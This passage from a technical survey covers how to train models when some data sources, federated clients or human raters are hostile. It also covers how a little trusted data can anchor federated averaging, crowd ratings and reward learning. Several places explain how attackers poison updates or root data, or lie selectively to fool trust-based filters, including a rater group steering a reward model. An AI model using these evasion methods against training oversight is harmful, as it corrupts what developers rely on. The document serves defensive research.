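where ℓ is the loss on a few examples the server holds. The first two terms measure how much the update would reduce that loss, and the last penalises large changes. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest, so b must be at least the number of hostile workers. In tests on the photographs with 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, Zeno was the only rule that always trained successfully, even though it scored each update on just four examples. The faults were false labels and reversed gradients, which are easier to catch than updates designed to fool the score.

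Xie and colleagues concluded that in theory a single example would be enough. In *Trial and Trust* (2025), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues found an error in the proof. The proof treats the held-out loss as an unbiased estimate of the true loss after the update, but the server has used the same examples to choose that update. An update can therefore pass because it happens to suit those examples.

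BANT can be run without knowing how many workers are hostile. It weights each update by how much it reduces the loss on the server's data, gives no weight to updates that increase the loss, and smooths the weights over time. For convex losses, its guarantee leaves one error term that depends on how much honest workers disagree and another that shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of examples on the server.

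Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, used a simpler filter. Their server computes a gradient from a small clean dataset and rejects any submitted gradient that is too far from it. Molodtsov and colleagues object that such filters depend heavily on the cut-off. A loose cut-off admits hostile updates, and a tight one rejects honest clients with unusual data.

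Some guarantees for "any number" of attackers cover only certain attacks. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) uses server data to score workers' reputations, but its proof covers only attackers who multiply the true gradient by a random factor. *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (Jin, He and Dai, 2019) uses no trusted server. Each honest worker treats its own data and model as the reference, and accepts other workers' models only if they are close to its own or seem likely to improve on it. The proof for one of the paper's two algorithms assumes that any false report a worker accepts differs from its own model by random noise that averages to zero, so it doesn't cover attackers who consistently push the model in one direction.

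### What the clients add

Although the guarantee depends on the trusted data, a server that ignored the clients and trained on that data alone would do much worse. In the digit experiments by Cao and colleagues, a model trained only on the root dataset had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Shestakov and colleagues found a larger gap on the photographs. A model trained on 100 trusted images reached at most 29% accuracy, and one trained on 1,500 reached 61%. Grad-BANT reached 84% with either amount of trusted data and ten clients, six of whom used false labels. A hundred images can be enough to identify which clients are helping, even though they are far too few to teach a model to recognise ten kinds of object.

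Worst-case guarantees for the earlier methods don't reflect this benefit. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, note that Zeno, ByGARS and Cao and Lai's filter all have error bounds of order √(d/N₀), little better than the bound for training on the clean data alone. In a model with millions of parameters, a small clean dataset gives a poor estimate of the whole gradient.

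Zhao and Wan use the clean data more selectively. Their server looks for directions in which the clients' gradients vary unusually widely, because attackers can shift the average a long way only by spreading the gradients out. It removes some of the most extreme reports, then estimates the gradient from the clean data in the directions that are still suspicious and from the clients' average in all the others. The server therefore needs the clean data for only a few directions instead of millions. Zhao and Wan prove that no method can do substantially better in general, given a minimum honest share and a limit on how much honest gradients vary.

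A trusted dataset works as a reference only if the attacker doesn't know the clean data. Suppose the clean examples have a mean of 5 and the honest reports cluster around 7. An attacker who knows the clean mean and controls half the reports can place a matching cluster around 3. Both clusters are equally far from the clean mean, so the server can't identify the honest one and can do no better than use the clean data alone. Zeno reduces this risk by drawing its test examples only after the updates have arrived. Molodtsov and colleagues consider a small public or synthetic dataset a practical choice for the server, but an attacker can also download a public dataset.

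### Later tests of FLTrust and Zeno

In October 2026, Shestakov and colleagues tested these methods again on the photographs, with ten clients and a larger model. They compared the best accuracy each one reached:

| Attack | Hostile clients | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Zeno | Grad-BANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.7% | 76.7% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| False labels | 60% | 27.6% | 70.4% | 36.1% | 86.2% |
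| Reversed updates | 60% | 33.1% | 59.4% | 85.9% | 87.8% |
| Random updates | 40% | 13.2% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 62.0% |
| Small shift within the honest spread | 60% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 53.9% |
| Reversed average of honest updates | 70% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 82.7% |

FLTrust and Zeno fell to about the level of guessing under three of the five attacks. Any test based on direction is vulnerable to the small shift, because a slightly altered honest update still points roughly the same way as g₀. FLTrust's other two failures are harder to explain. In a model with millions of parameters, a random update is almost perpendicular to g₀, and a reversed honest average should have a negative cosine, so both should get little or no weight unless g₀ is itself a poor guide. With no attack, FLTrust also did 15 points worse than plain averaging, compared with two points worse in the original study.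 The set-up or tuning may explain part of the result, and the researchers who ran the test have a competing method. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that the original error rates will hold on a different system.

### Choosing and protecting the root data

Shestakov and colleagues also varied the number of trusted images while 60% of the clients used false labels. Grad-BANT's best accuracy was about 84% with anything from 100 to 2,000 images, but the number of images affected stability. After 100 rounds, accuracy had fallen back to 68% with 100 images but was still 84% with 1,500 or more.

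The content of the images mattered more. Turning all 1,500 to greyscale lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and distorting them heavily lowered it by eight. With only five of the ten classes in the trusted set, accuracy peaked at 83% but fell to 64% by the end, and with two classes it never passed 16%. Without trucks in its trusted set, the server can't check whether an update makes the model better or worse at recognising them. If the same holds for synthetic data, slightly unrealistic examples should be tolerable but missing categories would not be.

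A representative dataset can be hard to get. Molodtsov and colleagues argue that requiring the server to hold samples of every client's data defeats the purpose of federated learning. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, divide the clients into groups with similar data and give each group its own intermediate server and root dataset. In a wildlife camera network, for example, each intermediate server could judge its group of cameras against local pictures. This requires more clean datasets and more trustworthy servers. In other cases the data already exist. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) studies a model that its provider first trains on clean data and then fine-tunes with clients. The provider keeps 1,000 of the original images, 100 per class, as a root dataset for FLTrust. The original FLTrust formula is undefined when every client's trust score is zero; in that case, the server applies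 its own update.

None of these measures helps if an attacker can change the root data. In the two-parameter example, if poisoned examples turn g₀ from (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the honest client's cosine becomes −0.6 and that of (0.1, −0.995) becomes −0.1, so both get zero weight. The update (−10, 0) now has a cosine of 1, and the combined update is (−1, 0), which is what the attacker wants. Adding honest clients like the first one wouldn't change this result.

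Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root data are poisoned, which could happen if an insider tampers with them or the operator collects them from the internet. They recommend having employees create and label the examples, which is practical for a hundred of them. They also suggest dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust, but leave this to future work. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes applying existing data-cleaning techniques to the root dataset. These can catch scattered mistakes, but a technique that looks for outliers would work only if most of the root data were already clean.

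## When honest sources are a minority

The methods in the previous section start with trusted data and use it to judge every update. An overseer can also start with the untrusted reports, use them to narrow the answer to a few candidates, and then use a little trusted information to pick one. This can require much less trusted information, because it only has to distinguish between those candidates.

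Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a project and only 20 of them are honest, so h = 0.2. The honest estimates all lie within a range of 2 million dollars. An overseer who knows these two facts can look for groups of at least 20 people whose estimates lie within a range that small. The hostile majority can form such groups too, and the reports don't show which group is honest. But 80 hostile people can fill only four more groups of 20, so the overseer has at most five separate candidates for the honest group.

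### Short lists and verified points

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two versions of this idea. In *list-decodable learning*, an algorithm outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the answer that honest data alone would give. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this notion in 2008. In *semi-verified learning*, the algorithm must output a single answer but also receives a few data points that someone has carefully checked.

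An overseer can turn either kind of method into the other. On the order of log L verified points are enough to choose one answer from a list of L candidates. If a method needs k verified points, the overseer can instead draw k points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as verified. Each time, all k are honest with probability about h^k, so after about (1/h)^k draws, at least one has probably produced a good answer. With h = 0.2 and k = 3, this gives a list of about 125 answers.

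Charikar and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that produces much shorter lists. If the honest data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, it lists a number of possible means of order 1/h. The best of these is within a distance of order

σ√(log(2/h)/h)

of the honest mean. This bound is about three times as large at h = 0.1 as at h = 0.5, and about 14 times as large at h = 0.01. As the honest share falls, the list gets longer and the guarantee for its best entry gets weaker.

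### Why there are only about 1/h candidates

If groups do not overlap and each has at least hn members, there can be at most 1/h of them. Hostile sources can reach this limit by splitting into groups as large as the honest one and imitating its level of agreement.

Groups can also overlap, which makes the counting harder. In the cost example, hostile people could submit many estimates just above the honest ones. Many slightly different ranges would then contain 20 people each, and some of those groups would include both honest and hostile people.

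Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, solved this problem with a condition on the honest reports. A set is *resilient* if removing a limited share of its members can't move its mean far. Their proof then runs as follows:

1. Collect resilient groups that have at least hn/2 members each and share no members, until no further group can join the collection. There are at most 2/h of them.
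2. These groups include at least half of the honest sources. Otherwise the honest sources left over would form another resilient group, and the collection wouldn't be complete.
3. The groups therefore contain at least hn/2 honest sources among at most n members. In at least one group, honest sources make up a share of h/2 or more.
4. That group and the honest set have enough members in common for resilience to apply to both. Both of their means are close to the mean of the shared members, and so to each other.

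With h = 0.2, this gives a list of at most ten means. At least one of them is within 80σ of the honest mean, where σ is the furthest the honest mean can move when 5% of the honest sources are removed. The factor of 80 is large, and searching through all possible groups takes exponential time. The argument is still useful because it applies whatever the hostile sources do.

### Many raters and one manager

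Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the same reasoning to ratings. A large number n of raters judge m items, each with a quality from 0 to 1, such as students' answers in an online course. A share h of the raters are reliable. The others can collude, and they know how the reliable raters behave. A manager wants to find the best share β of the items but has time to rate only a few.

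They proved that the manager can select items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best items, with a probability of at least 99%. Leaving out constant factors and logarithms, the work required is

- 1/(βh³ε⁴) ratings by each rater, and
- 1/(βε²) ratings by the manager.

If there are as many raters as items, neither number depends on n.

The natural approach is to group raters who agree with one another and then check each large group against the manager's ratings. But if each rater judges 100 random items out of a million, two raters have only 0.01 items in common on average, so the method has to find the groups without comparing raters directly.

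**Filling in the table.** A complete table would have a row for each rater and a column for each item. A cell would contain 1 if the item is in that rater's top share β, and 0 otherwise. The reliable raters broadly agree, so their rows are almost identical. The *rank* of a table is the smallest number of basic patterns that can be combined to produce all its rows. The reliable rows have a rank of about 1, however many there are.

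The algorithm looks for a table M that fits the submitted ratings while using few patterns. It multiplies each rating by the matching entry of M and makes the total as large as possible, subject to these limits:

- Every entry of M is between 0 and 1.
- Each row adds up to at most βm.
- The *nuclear norm* of M, which grows with the number and strength of its patterns, is at most (2/(hε))√(hβnm).

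The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values. It replaces the rank because computers can solve the resulting problem efficiently. Limiting the norm prevents the algorithm from giving every rater a separate pattern that fits that rater's errors. Raters whose ratings are compatible have to share patterns, and their independent errors largely cancel out.

The limit depends on how many groups hostile raters can form. The reliable raters' favourites make a block of ones with hn rows and βm columns, whose nuclear norm is √(hβnm). Hostile raters can create enough similar blocks to bring the total number of blocks to 1/h. The algorithm can't yet tell which block to keep, so the limit has to be large enough to allow all of them. The remaining factor of 2/ε comes from the proof, and Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether it is necessary.

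The limit on each row stops a different attack. Suppose a tenth of the items are good, and a hostile rater gives top marks to half of all items. Without the limit, that rater's row could contain five times as many ones as a reliable rater's and have more influence on the result.

**Choosing the rows.** The manager now rates a random selection of items. The algorithm scores each row of M by adding up the manager's ratings of the items that row favours. It keeps the hn rows with the highest scores, averages them, and converts the average into a definite set of items. Some of the rows it keeps may belong to hostile raters, but they do no harm if they favour good items.

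### Why the work doesn't grow with the dataset

Suppose there are as many raters as items, and each rater judges k items. Each item then receives about k ratings, of which about hk are reliable. Doubling both raters and items leaves these two figures unchanged.

The same cancellation occurs in the proof. Chance errors in the ratings can change the total for a table M by at most C√k times its nuclear norm, where C is a constant. Given the limit on the nuclear norm, the change is at most

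C√k × (2/(hε)) × n√(hβ).

For the final error to be of order ε, this must be no more than εhβkn/2. Both expressions are proportional to n, so it cancels, leaving

k ≥ 16C²/(βh³ε⁴).

If items outnumber raters, k must also grow in proportion to m/n, since someone has to rate every item.

The manager's work stays constant for the same reason an opinion poll doesn't need a bigger sample in a bigger country. Each row favours only a share β of the items, so only about that share of the manager's ratings is relevant to it, which gives the factor 1/β. The manager also doesn't need an accurate score for every row, because the proof uses only averages over hn rows. This avoids a term that would grow with log n.

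A constant amount of work can still be very large. If the hidden constants were all 1, with β = 0.1, h = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, each rater would need to submit 12.5 million ratings. The manager would need to submit 1,000, or about 6,000 with the logarithmic factor included. Raters would save work only if the dataset had more than 12.5 million items. Halving h would multiply the raters' work by eight but barely change the manager's.

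Steinhardt and colleagues expected that the raters' share of the work could be reduced, and suggested that the true requirement might be of order log(1/h)/(min(h, β)ε²), or about 1,600 ratings in this example. The manager's work can be reduced less, because it is already close to the minimum possible when h is no larger than β.

### Why the manager's ratings are indispensable

Suppose the reliable fifth of the raters give high marks to items A, B and C and low marks to D, E and F. A hostile fifth copy their behaviour but swap the two groups of items, giving high marks to D, E and F and low marks to A, B and C. The hostile raters make the same kinds of mistake as the reliable ones, equally often.

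Both groups are the same size and agree among themselves to the same degree. The remaining raters can form three more copies, each with the items in a different random order. The two-worlds argument then applies with five worlds, so no algorithm can choose the right group with probability above one fifth.

The manager's ratings break this symmetry because they refer to particular items. If the manager gives A a high mark and D a low one, the first group fits better than the second.

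The guarantee for this method also depends on what the reliable raters are like. Their errors must be independent, because the algorithm can't average out a mistake they all share. They must also broadly agree with the manager's ranking. Let q_j be the manager's average rating of item j, and a_j the average rating a particular reliable rater would give it. Whenever the manager prefers item j to item l, the rater's averages must satisfy

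q_j − q_l ≤ L(a_j − a_l) + ε₀.

Raters can therefore be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they see large differences in quality when the manager does. The final error is at most (L + 1)ε + ε₀. If the manager's ratings are yes or no and a reliable rater matches each with 60% probability, then L = 5. With ε₀ = 0, achieving a final error of 0.1 then takes about 81 times as many ratings per rater as with L = 1.

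The manager's items, like Zeno's test examples, must stay secret until the raters have reported. Otherwise, hostile raters could rate those items honestly and lie about the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore have the manager rate items last. Unlike gold questions, these items don't need answers prepared in advance.

Since raters count as reliable when they agree with the manager, a manager with a consistent bias will select raters who share it. The method protects the manager from being outvoted but doesn't correct the manager's own judgment.

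### Choosing among five candidates

The final choice can require little checking, as a simpler example shows. Suppose h = 0.2 and the overseer has reduced the reports to five candidate groups, each with a yes-or-no verdict on every item. The honest group's verdicts match the manager's on 90% of items, and each other group's verdicts match on at most 60%. The manager rates k randomly chosen items and picks the group whose verdicts best match those ratings.

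The manager chooses correctly if the honest group scores above 75% in the sample and all the others score below it. For this to fail, at least one group's score must differ from its true rate by 15 percentage points or more. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard limit on sampling error, puts the chance of this for any one group at no more than exp(−2k × 0.15²). Adding up the chances for all five groups gives a total of at most

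5 exp(−0.045k).

This falls below 5% when k is 103. The calculation doesn't depend on the dataset's size, so 103 items are enough whether the dataset has a thousand or a billion. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and a direct calculation for this example gives about 30.

The same formula shows what makes the choice expensive:

| Candidates | Honest group's match rate | Best rival's match rate | Items for 95% confidence |
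|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 103 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 118 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 60% | 221 |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 922 |
| 5 | 90% | 88% | 23,026 |

A longer list adds little work, but a rival that is almost as good as the honest group adds much more. But if the manager only cares about average accuracy, choosing such a rival by mistake does little damage.

The danger is greater when a few items matter much more than the rest. A hostile group could copy the honest verdicts on 99% of items and lie about the other 1%. A random sample of 103 items would miss all the lies about 36% of the time. Even a sample that caught one might not be enough to tell the two groups apart, because the honest group also disagrees with the manager on some items.

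### Asking about disputed questions

An overseer who can choose which questions to check may need even fewer trusted answers. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) studies how to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to examples, when a share h of crowd workers always give the correct label and the rest can be hostile. An expert can answer a few questions, called golden queries.

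A wrong label can receive at most a share 1 − h of the votes, because the honest workers, who make up a share h, never choose it. If more than a share 1 − h agree on a label, it must be right. Otherwise, each label has at least a share h of the votes. The expert's answer then identifies everyone who chose the wrong label, and the overseer can drop them.

If 40% of the workers are honest, one golden query (a question answered by the expert) is enough. On a question where neither label has more than 60% of the votes, removing the workers who disagree with the expert eliminates at least 40% of the workers, all of them hostile. Honest workers then make up at least two-thirds of those who remain. For a smaller honest share h, the algorithm uses at most 2/h golden queries.

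Honest workers who never make mistakes are hard to find. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) allow honest workers occasional errors and raise the majority that counts as safe to compensate. The number of trusted answers still doesn't grow with the training set. But an honest worker's chance of error on each question must be below h/16, where h is the share of workers who are honest. If 80% of workers are hostile, honest workers must be right more than 98.75% of the time, which few crowds could achieve on difficult questions.

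Correct sources can be a minority even when no sources are hostile. Zeng and Shen cite an experiment in which more than 60% of respondents confidently said that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. A few trusted answers can help an overseer find knowledgeable sources as well as honest ones.

### Smaller minorities and many more raters

With enough raters, the honest share can be tiny. In Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, each rater judges r yes-or-no items chosen at random, and honest raters are right about each with probability p. The overseer also learns the true answers to a few random items. They proved that this is enough to recover almost all the answers if

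h > 1/(2p)^r.

With r = 1, this is the threshold h > 1/(2p) for a simple majority vote. Letting each rater judge more items lowers it rapidly:

| Items per rater | Threshold if honest raters are always right | Threshold if they are right 90% of the time | Order of raters needed for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 1 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 1 billion |
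| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10³⁰ |

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose each rater judges two items and 30% of raters are honest and always right. Each pair of items has four possible combinations of answers. The correct combination receives at least 30% of the reports on that pair. The other three share at most 70%, so at least one receives less than 25%, and the overseer can rule it out.

Ruling out one combination of answers gives little information about a single pair, but 1,000 items form almost 500,000 pairs. Meister and Valiant show that the complete sets of answers consistent with the constraints on every pair fall into a small number of clusters of nearly identical sets, so a few verified items are enough to identify a cluster. For example, if the reports show only that every pair of items has matching answers, then the answers are either all yes or all no, and verifying one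 item determines which.

This method fails at the threshold, where exactly a quarter of the raters are honest. The hostile raters can then divide themselves equally among the three wrong combinations for each pair. This makes all four combinations equally common, so the reports contain no information about the answers.

A few errors can remain even above the threshold. Suppose the overseer can rule out only that both answers in any pair of items are no. Then at most one answer is no, but finding which one, if any, could require checking almost the whole dataset.

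The method's main obstacle is the number of raters it requires. If each rater rates r of n items, the proof requires enough reports on every possible set of r items, which takes on the order of n^r raters. With 1,000 items and ten per rater, that is on the order of 10^30 raters. The method is more realistic with two items per rater, but more than a quarter of raters must then be honest.

Meister and Valiant also apply the method where nobody is lying. A company with a large survey of customers might want to know what students prefer but have no record of which customers were students. It could hire a few students to rate some randomly chosen products and use their answers to extract students' preferences from the survey. The algorithm recovers the views of whichever group supplied the verified answers, if that group is large enough.

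### More accurate lists

An overseer who needs a precise answer may have to accept a longer list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) studies how to estimate the mean of honest reports when each report is made up of d numbers and the honest reports follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With a list of order 1/h entries, the best entry may still be off by a distance of order √log(1/h). Earlier work had shown that this error is unavoidable unless the list is much longer.

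The number of separate groups doesn't limit the number of precise candidates, because hostile sources can surround the honest cluster with similar reports, leaving many overlapping positions where it might be. Earlier proofs found a group that overlapped the honest set, but the overlap might be an unusual part of that set, with a mean different from the mean of the whole set.

Chen and colleagues proved that a list can include an entry within any chosen distance ε of the honest mean if its length is

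L = exp(c log²(1/h)/ε²),

where c is a constant. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better. The length doesn't depend on d, but it increases very quickly as ε falls. If c were 1 and a quarter of the reports were honest, an error of 0.5 would require about 2,200 candidates. An error of 0.1 would require more than 10⁸³.

Choosing from even such a long list takes relatively few trusted points, on the order of log(L)/ε². With the same assumptions about constants, that is about 31 trusted points for an error of 0.5 and about 19,000 for an error of 0.1. Estimating the mean from trusted data alone would take about d/ε² points, or 4 million and 100 million for the same two errors if each report contains a million numbers.

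The requirements for untrusted data and computing time are much larger. For fixed values of h and ε, both grow only polynomially with d, which counts as efficient in theory. But the number of reports required also includes a term of order exp(L). With 2,200 candidates, that term alone is far larger than any dataset could be. The savings in trusted data therefore cannot be achieved in practice until someone finds a way to produce the list from far fewer reports.

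## Reward learning when some raters are hostile

Developers fitting a reward model to comparisons can narrow the candidates to two, a reward and its exact opposite, if they know who made each comparison and each rater either judges honestly, guesses or consistently reverses an honest judgment. A few trusted comparisons, or an honest majority, are then enough to choose between the two. Many datasets don't record who made each comparison. With those datasets, developers know at most what share of the comparisons could be false and have to rely on other anchors.

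### A reward and its mirror image

Suppose each rater k has a *signed trust* w_k, and the rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B is

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(w_k ΔR), where ΔR = R(A) − R(B).

With w_k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with w_k = 0 picks either option with equal probability, and a rater with w_k = −1 reverses an honest rater's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

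Suppose A's true reward is 0.85 higher than B's, and three honest raters and one hostile rater compare the two answers many times. The honest raters pick A 70% of the time and the hostile one picks it 30% of the time. Two sets of values explain this equally well:

| ΔR | Trust in the trio | Trust in the fourth rater | Trio picks A | Fourth rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | −1 | 70% | 30% |
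| −0.85 | −1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |

The predictions depend only on the product w_kΔR, which stays the same if both factors change sign. This creates a *sign ambiguity*, because (R, w) and (−R, −w) predict the same data however many comparisons the raters make. Choosing the wrong sign is about the worst mistake possible, since a system trained on −R learns to give the answers that people like least.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proved that overlapping comparisons can determine everything that matters about R and the raters' trusts except the sign. Doubling R and halving every trust also leaves every prediction unchanged, but developers can fix the scale by requiring the largest trust to have an absolute value of 1. The proof requires comparisons that link all the items and enough shared comparisons to link all the raters.

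Without shared items, the ambiguity can be much worse. If four raters judge four separate sets of items, and the model can give each item any score, then each rater's trust can change sign along with the scores for that rater's items, which makes 16 possible readings instead of two. In practice a reward model computes scores from features of the items, so one rater's comparisons also affect the scores of items that only other raters have seen. Hosseini and colleagues rely on this in their experiments, but their proof doesn't cover it.

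### How the majority picks the sign

Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns the reward and the trusts together. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains an agent from comparisons of its behaviour.) It takes small steps that make the recorded choices more probable. Let y be 1 if rater k picked A and 0 if the rater picked B. Each comparison moves w_k in proportion to

(y − σ(w_kΔR)) × ΔR.

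When w_k is zero, σ(w_kΔR) is one half. A choice that agrees with the current reward then raises the rater's trust, and a choice that disagrees lowers it by the same amount. Over many comparisons this separates three kinds of rater:

- A rater who usually agrees with R gains positive trust, and the method believes that rater's answers.
- A rater who guesses moves up and down equally often. If the trust has drifted away from zero, the average step brings it back, so the method largely ignores the answers.
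- A rater who usually disagrees gains negative trust, and the method reads the answers in reverse.

The method measures raters against the current R. If R is inverted, every average step changes direction, and the method learns to accept the liars' ratings and reverse the honest ones. The outcome therefore depends on which way R moves first.

TriTrust-PBRL starts with a reward of zero for everything and the same trust in every rater. Because the reward difference ΔR is zero, the first step changes only the reward. Each rater pushes ΔR by y − ½ per comparison. In the example, an honest rater's average push is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and a hostile rater's is −0.2. Three honest raters and one hostile rater push by 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, towards the truth, while one honest rater and three hostile ones push by −0.4, away from it. After that, raters who agree with the first result gain trust, which reinforces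 that result.

Signed trust relies on an honest majority as its anchor, just as an ordinary vote does, so it doesn't lower the honest-share threshold. With three honest raters out of four, a standard Bradley–Terry fit would also get the sign right, but the hostile rater's answers would shrink the fitted gap to 0.41. Reversing those answers brings the gap back to 0.85.

In the first step, a rater's influence also grows with the number of comparisons they submit. If training draws comparisons at random and the hostile rater has submitted three times as many as each honest one, the hostile rater's push cancels out the honest raters' push. Developers who rely on this method should therefore limit how many comparisons each rater contributes, or give each rater the same total weight, and make sure nobody has more than one account.

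### Tests with simulated raters

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true reward. Each rater compared 256 pairs that no other rater saw. A run counted as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. They ran each mixture with 200 random seeds, once starting from zero reward and once from a large random reward:

| Raters | Correct from zero | Correct from a large random start |
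|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable raters and one adversary, the zero start gave the reliable raters an average trust of 0.84 and the adversary −0.84. When a guesser replaced the adversary, the guesser's trust was about zero.

With a reliable majority, a random start found the right sign less than half the time. This is probably because a large random reward predicts everyone's choices badly, so the first steps push all the trusts below zero. The reward model then learns from everyone's answers in reverse, which produces the wrong sign when most raters are honest and the right one when most are hostile. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. Reversing the true reward turns one mixture into the other, so their success rates should add up to about 100%,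 as they do in the table.

The start doesn't have to be exactly zero. When the typical initial gap between two items was 0.5 or less, success stayed at 92% or higher for every mixture with a reliable majority. A neural network's default settings produce a gap of roughly 0.5. The large random start had a typical gap of about 1.4.

The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, guessing and adversarial raters. When the method started from zero, it found the right sign in about 99% of runs if reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. It did about as well as chance if the numbers were equal, and usually chose the wrong sign if adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Guessers made little difference, although a large number of them could blur the boundary. The boundary matches the condition f < q(n − f) from the section on model updates, which doesn't count guessers toward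 the honest majority. From a large random start, the average success rate with a reliable majority was only about 57%.

Some adversaries in these tests were weaker or less consistent. One kind reversed its judgments but made more random errors, and the method's trust in it was negative but closer to zero. Another kind lied on a random quarter or half of its comparisons and was reliable on the rest, and the method's trust in it ended up near zero or slightly positive. When there were also three reliable raters, the method found the right sign in every run that started from zero.

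A hostile rater who understands the method would therefore not lie on every comparison, because the method can learn to reverse a consistent liar's answers and use them. Lying only on the comparisons that matter most would be more effective. Suppose every pair has a reward gap of 0.85 and a rater reverses a tenth of their honest judgments. The rater then picks the better answer 66% of the time instead of 70%, and the best-fitting trust is still 0.78. If all the lies concern one subject, a single trust value for each rater can't reveal that. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

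**Simulated robots.** The researchers also added signed trust to PEBBLE, an existing system that alternates between collecting comparisons and training an agent on the reward model. In three tasks, four simulated raters compared recordings of a simulated robot, and one of the four always preferred the worse behaviour. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE hardly ever succeeded, and RIME, a method that filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of lying.

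RIME was designed for scattered errors, so a rater who lies every time is an unusually hard test for it. The result still shows that filtering can discard useful information. In a walking task with five raters and only 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable raters, two guessers and an adversary led to an average score of 533. Replacing the adversary with a third guesser lowered it to 263. The adversary was more useful than a guesser in three of four such pairings when there were few comparisons, though the gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons. Where adversaries dominated the group, extra comparisons didn't improve results as they did elsewhere.

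The method also needed an extra weight to more quickly reduce the influence of raters with low trust. Without it, the score in the walking task levelled off at about 550 instead of 950, because the reward model kept learning from the two guessers while trust in them was still falling.

### Other ways to choose the sign

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes raters with a probability instead of a signed trust. Rater k reports a judgment that follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_k and the reverse with probability 1 − q_k:

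P(k prefers A to B) = q_k σ(ΔR) + (1 − q_k) σ(−ΔR).

A reliable rater has q_k near 1, a guesser has ½ and an adversary has 0. The raters' comparisons alone can't determine the sign of R, because replacing R with −R and every q_k with 1 − q_k leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that Crowd-BT uses gold-standard answers to estimate each rater's initial reliability. Those answers can also determine the sign of R, because raters can be checked against them before the model has learned any reward.

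Shejole and colleagues wanted to rank a fixed set of items without gold answers. They used the same signed-trust formula as TriTrust-PBRL, starting with a reward of zero for every item and a trust of 0.8 in every worker. On about 250,000 real judgments of which of two faces looked older, their method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a plain Bradley–Terry fit. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove unreliable workers, which may have left little to gain. The researchers then added fake workers who guessed, always chose the same side of the screen or gave reversed answers. Methods that estimate reliability held up much better than the plain fit when up to 44% of workers were fake.

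Two of their other findings are hard to reconcile with the sign ambiguity. In one set of simulations, they drew each worker's trust at random from between −1 and 1, so on average half the workers were hostile. Any method given only the comparisons should then reverse the ranking about half the time, but theirs stayed accurate. They also found that starting every worker at a negative trust worked exactly as well as starting at a positive trust of the same size, which they attributed to the symmetry of the formula. But the symmetry only means that the two solutions fit the data equally well. One of them ranks the items backwards and should score badly, so some other part of the procedure or the scoring must have corrected the sign.

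The ambiguity also disappears if developers assume that no rater does worse than random guessing. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Pavel Czempin and colleagues that makes this assumption by keeping every rater's expertise at zero or above. The method also uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose among versions of the reward model saved during training.

Trusted comparisons can show whether a learned reward has the correct sign, even when most raters are hostile. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, TriTrust-PBRL learned the reversed reward, and changing its sign would have corrected it. If trusted comparisons agree with the correct sign 70% of the time, a majority vote over 15 of them identifies it with 95% probability. At 90% agreement, three comparisons are enough. Hosseini and colleagues name external anchors of this kind as a direction for future work.

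This repair works only on liars who reverse the truth. A hostile group can also agree on a different reward, for example by always favouring answers that recommend one company's products. If the group outnumbers the honest raters, the model learns the group's reward. The honest raters may then look like guessers, because their choices have little to do with the company, and neither R nor −R is close to what they want. The trusted comparisons would agree with R and with −R about half the time each, so we could at least use them to detect that something was wrong.

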